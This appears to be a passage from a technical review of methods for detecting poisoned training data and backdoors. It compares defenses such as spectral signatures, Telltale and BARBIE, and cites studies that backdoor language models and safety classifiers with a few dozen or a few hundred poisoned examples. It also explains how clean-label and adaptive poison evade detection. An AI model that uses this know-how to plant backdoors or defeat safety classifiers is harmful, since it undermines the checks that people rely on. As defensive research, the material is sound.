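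The assumption can fail because the margin must rise steeply at some number of poisoned images, but that may not be the number in the random subsets. This happened in a test with changed labels and 5 percent of the training set poisoned. Subsets of half the training set still contained so much poison that one more poisoned image made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was near zero. Even when computed with the true list of poisoned images, the strength estimates ranked poison above clean images with an AUROC of only 0.61. Subsets of 30 percent raised this to 0.99. But Khaddaj and colleagues found the cause by looking at the poisoned images, which a real defender cannot identify.

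Rare legitimate groups can also be strong features. Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of a rare dog breed, for which one more training image quickly improves accuracy. They point out that a natural feature stronger than the planted trigger would make a better trigger, so a defense has no reason to prefer finding the planted one. That is reasonable for someone worried about manipulated inputs, but a developer who deletes the rare breed's images still ends up with a classifier that can't recognise the breed. The search, like k-means, always returns something, because even a clean dataset has a strongest feature.

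### Natural backdoors

Natural features that work as triggers are common. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 downloaded models with no known poisoning and found 315 natural backdoors, at least one in every model. A patch covering 0.9 percent of the image made one ImageNet network assign 94 percent of the validation images to a single class. The word "tomatoes" could reverse 90 percent of a film-review classifier's answers.

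Some of these are less alarming than the total suggests, because one type of trigger replaces half the image with half of a picture from another class, so a changed answer is hardly a fault. Small patches are better evidence of a fault, and they succeeded 88 percent of the time on average across 20 CIFAR-10 networks. Tao and colleagues think the training data are the main cause, because triggers they built using three networks mostly worked on others with different architectures.

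They also tested activation clustering on ImageNet networks. For each class, they compared the silhouette score of clean validation images alone with the score after adding images that contained a natural trigger. The scores overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher than sets with triggered images. This is weak evidence about how well the method detects poison, because the triggered images were never part of the training data. But it shows that a high silhouette score can occur without an attack.

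### Varied classes in which detection worked

Greater variety within a class does not always hide poison. Tran and colleagues tested this by merging cats and dogs into one class, "pets". They added triggered cars labelled "pets" in some runs and triggered pets labelled "automobile" in others. In all 16 runs, filtering with spectral signatures left at most 6 poisoned images, and the attack success rate after retraining was 0.3 percent or less.

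Large subgroups therefore don't necessarily interfere with detection, but cats and dogs are equally common in CIFAR-10. If the top direction had separated them, both would have been about equally far from the class average, and neither would have looked like a small group of outliers. A legitimate group about as small as the poison is a harder test. Chen and colleagues tried something closer to this with a class of American warning signs, which included pedestrian crossings, merging lanes and road dips. Activation clustering separated these perfectly from triggered stop and speed-limit signs. But poison made up 30 percent of that class, so it was probably much more common than most of the legitimate sign types.

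### Checks that use more than oddness

A defender can also test an unusual group before deleting it. In the retraining test of Chen and colleagues, a new network trained without the group classifies its members. Clean groups passed even when the new network misclassified many of their members. For the handwritten digit 5, it correctly labeled only 57 percent of the removed clean examples, but its errors were spread over several other digits. The correct label was still 9.4 times as common as the most frequent wrong one, far above the threshold of 1.

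The test is less safe for a rare group that resembles one other class. When Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues made EPIc remove the rare faces as early as possible, the network's accuracy on its worst group was only 35 percent. With two classes, that gives a score of 35/65, or about 0.54, which would count as poison. The comparison is rough because EPIc also removed other images and the accuracy was measured on test images. Still, a network trained on hardly any blond men may well classify them as "not blond", just as a clean network classifies a triggered airplane as an airplane.

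A person can often settle such cases quickly. Chen and colleagues shrank the images in a cluster and arranged them in a mosaic. One mosaic for the label "speed limit" showed stop signs with a yellow note on them. For film reviews, they listed the most characteristic words in each cluster. The list for the smaller cluster of "negative" reviews included the attacker's signature along with "good" and "fun". Ten mosaics of 375 images each would cover everything the spectral rule deletes from CIFAR-10, and a reviewer would recognise a group of fire engines as trucks.

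The reviewer succeeds by knowing what trucks and stop signs look like, which the activations do not show. That knowledge helps most when the labels are wrong. In Khaddaj and colleagues' attack the labels are correct, so a reviewer who saw cats wearing hats labelled "cat" might reasonably keep them.

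## Poisoned examples that do not stand out

A human reviewer may miss correctly labelled poison such as the cats in hats, and the activations may not reveal it either.

### Poison with correct labels

With a clean-label backdoor, only the grey pixel distinguishes a poisoned bird from an ordinary one.

The network also learns less about the pixel from a poisoned image whose label is correct. Suppose a partly trained network that ignores the pixel gives an airplane mislabelled as a bird a 1 percent chance of being a bird. The same network might give a real bird with the pixel a 95 percent chance. The error in the bird score is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 for the airplane and 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 for the bird. Other things being equal, a training step on the bird therefore strengthens the response to the pixel only about a twentieth as much. This helps explain why clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned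 examples.

If the attack works anyway, the network must respond to the pixel, but the response can be hard to recognise. In the two-unit layer, an average bird has activations (3, 0.2). If the pixel adds 4 to the second unit, the poisoned bird has activations (3, 4.2) and is easy to find. But the lower layers may have turned the pixel into ordinary evidence for "bird", which would add 4 to the first unit instead. The poisoned bird would then have activations (7, 0.2), like those of an unusually clear photograph of a bird.

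### Neighbors with other labels

Clean-label poison without a trigger can look normal to a person but still have activations that reveal it. Suppose an attacker wants the network to classify one photograph of an airplane as a frog. In *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) studied attacks in which the poisoned images look like frogs and are labeled "frog", but have activations close to the airplane's.

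Their defense finds each training image's nearest neighbors in the last hidden layer, whatever their labels. If the image's own label is not the most common one among the neighbors, the defense deletes the image. The number of neighbors should be more than twice the number of poisoned images, so that the poison cannot form a majority.

In one attack on CIFAR-10, this check with 5,000 neighbors removed 799 of the 800 poisoned images and 0.6 percent of the clean ones. Deleting the images farthest from their class average removed only 395 of the poisoned images. The narrow-layer procedure compares images only within a class, so it would miss this clue, but a defender could easily add a neighbor check.

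However, Peri and colleagues computed the activations with a network already trained on clean data. A network trained on the poisoned images learns to classify them as frogs. This probably moves their activations closer to those of other frogs, so more of their neighbors would share their label.

The neighbor check also did worse against later attacks. In *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024) tested it on networks already trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. They froze each network and trained a new classifier on its features, using about 50 images per class. Poison made up 14 percent of this dataset. The table gives the attack success rate and the accuracy on ordinary test images, averaged over four architectures. Without a defense, every attack counted here succeeded, and training on clean data alone gave 89.6 percent accuracy.

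| Attack | Neighbor check: success / accuracy | Spectral signatures: success / accuracy | Characteristic vectors: success / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 8.4% / 89.5% | 2.9% / 85.1% | 2.9% / 89.6% |
| Bullseye polytope | 66.1% / 87.4% | 55.4% / 67.0% | 4.2% / 89.6% |
| Gradient matching | 47.7% / 87.4% | 66.0% / 64.6% | 4.0% / 89.6% |

This was a severe test for methods that look for a small group. All the poison had the same label, so it probably outnumbered the clean images with that label. The neighbor check generally worked when there was less poison.

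De Gaspari and colleagues' own method, in the last column, uses layers at every depth of the network. Many image networks contain batch-normalization layers, which rescale activations during training. At each of these layers, the method records the mean and variance of each channel (the grid of activations that one filter produces). These numbers form the image's characteristic vector, which has about 9,600 entries in a standard ResNet-18. The method computes a similar vector for each class and deletes any image whose vector is closer to another class's vector than to that of its own class.

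It therefore measures how close an image has come to another class instead of how unusual the image is for its own. De Gaspari and colleagues argue that such an attack can succeed only by moving its images toward the other class. The poisoned images that overlapped with clean ones had mostly failed as poison, so missing them did little harm.

A layer of 16 units near the output contains no such record of the earlier layers. The method also needs a pretrained network and does not yet work for one trained from scratch, like the network in the narrow-layer proposal.

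### A few dozen examples

An attacker who wants to avoid notice would rather use very little poison, and recent experiments suggest that a little is enough. In the 2025 experiments mentioned earlier, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute backdoored language models of very different sizes with 250 poisoned documents. They trained 72 models, some on half or twice the usual amount of text. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and it is unclear whether more harmful behavior follows the same pattern.

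Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, found a similar result for classifiers that screen requests to a language model for dangerous content. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on about 8,000, 16,500 or 33,000 examples. At each size, 32 poisoned examples were enough to create a backdoor that worked almost every time. In a classifier that Anthropic uses internally, 32 poisoned examples produced a backdoor that worked on 67 of 100 test inputs, and 128 produced one that worked on all 100. Each of these two results comes from a single training run.

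A larger dataset therefore gives the defender more to search without adding to the attacker's work. The 32 poisoned examples are about 0.1 percent of the set of 33,000. A reviewer who read 500 examples chosen at random would have only a 39 percent chance of seeing any of them.

Having few poisoned examples also weakens any method that has to learn the poison's direction from the data. In the two-unit example, poison making up 5 percent of the class raised the variance along the line between the groups from 0.25 to 1.23. At 0.5 percent, or about 25 images, it raises the variance only to 0.35. If the clean examples had a standard deviation of 0.6 in some other direction, the variance there would be 0.36, and the top direction would miss the poison. The spectral signature lemma likewise requires a greater distance between the groups when poison is scarcer.

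A detector that scores each image by its distance from the clean average does not depend on group size in this way. The 25 images are still about nine standard deviations from the average bird. But the detector needs a good estimate of how clean images vary, and with so little poison, an even larger share of flagged images is likely to be clean.

### Newer detectors against harder poison

Attackers can also design poisoned examples to be less separate from clean ones. Adap-Blend is one such attack. In the label-smoothing experiments, activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE each removed less than 3 percent of its poisoned examples after ordinary training.

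One response is to examine training loss instead of activations. *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) proposes Telltale, which records the loss on every training example after each epoch. It discards the values from before the network converged and compresses the rest. It then uses a Fourier transform to describe how quickly and how strongly each example's loss fluctuates, and groups the examples with DBSCAN, the clustering method that CSC also uses. Four similar examples are enough to start a cluster, so Telltale can still find a small group.

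Gao and colleagues compared Telltale on CIFAR-10 with two earlier detectors, ASSET and CT, which both require a set of clean examples. Each entry gives the share of poison the detector found, followed by the share of clean examples it wrongly flagged:

| Training data | ASSET | CT | Telltale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label backdoor (Narcissus), 0.05% of whole set | 90.7% / 1.5% | 12.0% / 8.3% | 96.0% / 0.6% |
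| Adap-Blend, 0.3% of whole set | 65.3% / 24.6% | 93.5% / 4.9% | 95.3% / 2.0% |
| Backdoor that works on only one original class, 2% of whole set | 73.4% / 37.5% | 96.8% / 2.4% | 97.6% / 0.5% |
| No poison | – / 37.0% | – / 6.6% | – / 1.2% |

The clean-label result is the most impressive, because the attack poisoned only 25 images, or 0.05 percent of CIFAR-10, and the backdoor worked 98 percent of the time. Telltale found about 24 of the 25. It also flagged roughly 300 clean images, so more than nine in ten of the flagged images were clean, but losing 300 of 50,000 images is a small loss.

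Poisoned images had lower losses than clean ones in a basic patch attack and higher losses in the clean-label attack. A rule that deletes the examples with the lowest loss would therefore catch the poisoned images in the patch attack but miss those in the clean-label attack. The high losses suggest that these clean-label images were hard to fit, unlike the bird in the calculation above, which was easy to fit.

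The best epochs to examine apparently depend on what the defender measures. Telltale, which uses losses, found 96 percent of the clean-label poison when it used only some epochs and 84 percent when it used all of them. CSC looks for clusters of activations in the first ten epochs.

Telltale's success shows that poisoned examples can be detected from each example's loss, recorded many times during training. A defender who saved the bottleneck activations and output weights after every epoch could compute these losses. This is encouraging for bottleneck layers, but it also makes them less necessary, because every classifier already produces a loss.

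The evidence is limited because Adap-Blend targets detectors that rely on activations. An attacker who knew about Telltale could try to imitate the loss patterns of clean examples, but Gao and colleagues do not test such an attack.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *BARBIE*, keep the activations but stop measuring distances between them. They measure how strongly one set of activations controls the output when mixed with another. Let v_b and v_k be the activations of two inputs that the network assigns to classes b and k. The relative competition score is the smallest share of v_k that changes the answer from b to k:

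RCS(b→k) = the smallest β for which (1 − β)v_b + βv_k gives the answer k

A high score means v_b dominates. In a clean network trained on CIFAR-10, the average scores shown for two classes were 0.44 and 0.52. Triggered inputs averaged 0.65 with a simple patch backdoor and 0.35 with a backdoor designed to reduce separation, so an unusually low score can also be a warning sign.

BARBIE needs no data. It constructs artificial activations for each class, computes scores from them and compares these with the scores of clean networks. In tests on more than 10,000 networks, it detected an average of 99.98 percent of those with backdoors designed to evade activation-based detectors. Its detection rate on clean-label backdoors was on average 11.5 percentage points higher than earlier methods achieved.

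These figures concern whole networks. BARBIE can detect that a network has a backdoor, but it does not identify the training images responsible. A developer could use it as a final check after deleting suspicious images and retraining.

The score also loses much of its value in a bottleneck layer directly before a linear output layer. Suppose there are only two classes, and let m_b be the lead of class b at v_b and m_k the lead of class k at v_k. Mixing the activations mixes the leads in the same proportions, so the answer changes at

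β = m_b / (m_b + m_k)

Mixing an ordinary bird image with an airplane image gives a score of 0.5 when both have a lead of 4. Replacing the bird with a triggered image that has a lead of 9 gives 0.69. The score therefore depends only on the outputs, and a poisoned image with the same lead as a typical bird would get a typical score. The method can use more information in an earlier layer, where the rest of the network is nonlinear.

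### A layer that the poison has trained

The narrow-layer procedure has a circular weakness, because the poisoned labels help train the layer that the defender uses to find them. The defender can reduce this influence by using trusted clean examples or features learned without labels.

Trusted examples show what clean activations look like, but they don't guarantee accurate detection. ASSET uses them and still flagged 37 percent of a completely clean dataset. Trusted examples may also be hard to get, and Le and colleagues warn that many defenses work less well when clean examples are scarce.

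Self-supervised learning trains a network without labels, so a false label can't affect the network's activations. In SimCLR, one widely used method, the network receives two randomly altered versions of each image and learns to give them similar activations, while keeping them different from those of other images. A small trigger also has little effect on the activations, so those of an airplane with a grey pixel should stay close to those of other airplanes.

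*Backdoor Defense through Self-Supervised and Generative Learning* (Sabolić, Grubišić and Šegvić, 2024) describes a detector built on such features. For each class, the detector estimates how common a set of activations is among images with that label. It then compares how well an image fits its own label with how well it fits the best alternative. For example, an airplane image with a trigger and the label "bird" fits "airplane" better. Some clean-label attacks distort images so heavily that the images fit no other class at all, which is a different sign of poisoning. After removing suspicious images, the defender trains a new classifier and fine-tunes it on the removed images with corrected labels.

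The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 for this method and two others. Adaptive splitting separates clean from suspicious examples using a few trusted images per class. Decoupled training also starts with self-supervised learning.

| Attack | No defense | Adaptive splitting | Decoupled training | Sabolić and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC (clean-label), 2.5% of whole set | 99.3% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
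| Adap-Patch, 1% of whole set | 80.9% | 100.0% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Adap-Blend, 1% of whole set | 64.9% | 93.9% | 100.0% | 0.2% |

Adaptive splitting failed against the two attacks designed to reduce separation despite using trusted images, and decoupled training failed against Adap-Blend despite using self-supervised learning. How a defense uses its features evidently matters as much as where they come from. *Seal Your Backdoor with Variational Defense* (2025) warns that attackers can exploit the rules defenses use to split a dataset, and proposes inferring a corrected label for each example instead.

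Sabolić and colleagues also ran their detector on features from a network trained with the poisoned labels. An attack that overlays a faint picture then succeeded 76.4 percent of the time, compared with 0.8 percent for self-supervised features, and accuracy on clean images fell from 92 to 77 percent. Both kinds of features worked against an attack that warps images. This is the most direct evidence that training on poisoned labels can spoil the features a defender wants to inspect.

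Self-supervised detection also has limits. When Sabolić and colleagues poisoned 0.1 percent of the training set, or 50 images, their method failed to identify the target class, and the attack succeeded 99 percent of the time. Decoupled training reduced that success rate to 2.5 percent. An image of a real bird with a faint trigger and no other distortion could also be hard to detect, because its features would resemble those of other birds and its label would be correct.

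A defender can save time by downloading a pretrained network. CLIP, which was trained on images and captions, worked about as well as SimCLR in these tests. But attackers can poison the training data of pretrained networks too, so the defender has to trust the supplier.

These methods do not assume premise 2. Self-supervised features contain no special route from the poisoned airplane to "bird", so the image is just an airplane with the wrong label. A bottleneck layer in a self-supervised network might still be useful, since the training loss rewards differences between individual images, but the defender would be looking for labelling mistakes and distorted images.

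### How far to trust published detection rates

Most of the figures above come from the people who designed the defenses. *The Last Line of Defense*, a November 2025 review by Abad and colleagues, covers how methods were tested in 183 papers on backdoor defenses. About 73 percent of the papers used only MNIST or CIFAR-10, and 58 percent considered an attacker who adapts to the defense. Few tested clean-label attacks, and most did not discuss what the defense does to a clean network.

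The reviewers then ran more than 3,000 experiments with 15 defenses on three datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the average attack success rate after filtering with spectral signatures was 41 percent with 0.5 percent of the training set poisoned and 95 percent with 20 percent poisoned. These averages cover several networks and attacks, and part of the increase is probably due to stronger backdoors. Still, the filtering worked far less well than in many of Tran and colleagues' tests, where it removed nearly all the poisoned examples.

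Narcissus, the clean-label attack that Telltale detected, was especially difficult to defend against. On CIFAR-100, the defenses that nearly eliminated it also reduced accuracy on clean images to below 10 percent. Trap and Replace offered a better compromise, with an attack success rate of 22 percent and an accuracy of 53 percent.

Chance also affected the results. Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times for each defense, with a simple patch on 0.5 percent of CIFAR-100 images. Accuracy on clean images was stable for most defenses, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of them. A published result from a single run may therefore be unusually good or bad.

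The review may understate how well some methods work, because it used each defense's default settings without adjusting them to the dataset. It did not test Telltale, BARBIE or the detector of Sabolić and colleagues, so it does not confirm or contradict their results. Telltale found 98.7 percent of the poison in a test on ImageNet with 1,000 classes, but 1 percent of that training set is more than 12,000 images. Its tests with 25 clean-label images and with Adap-Blend were on CIFAR-10.
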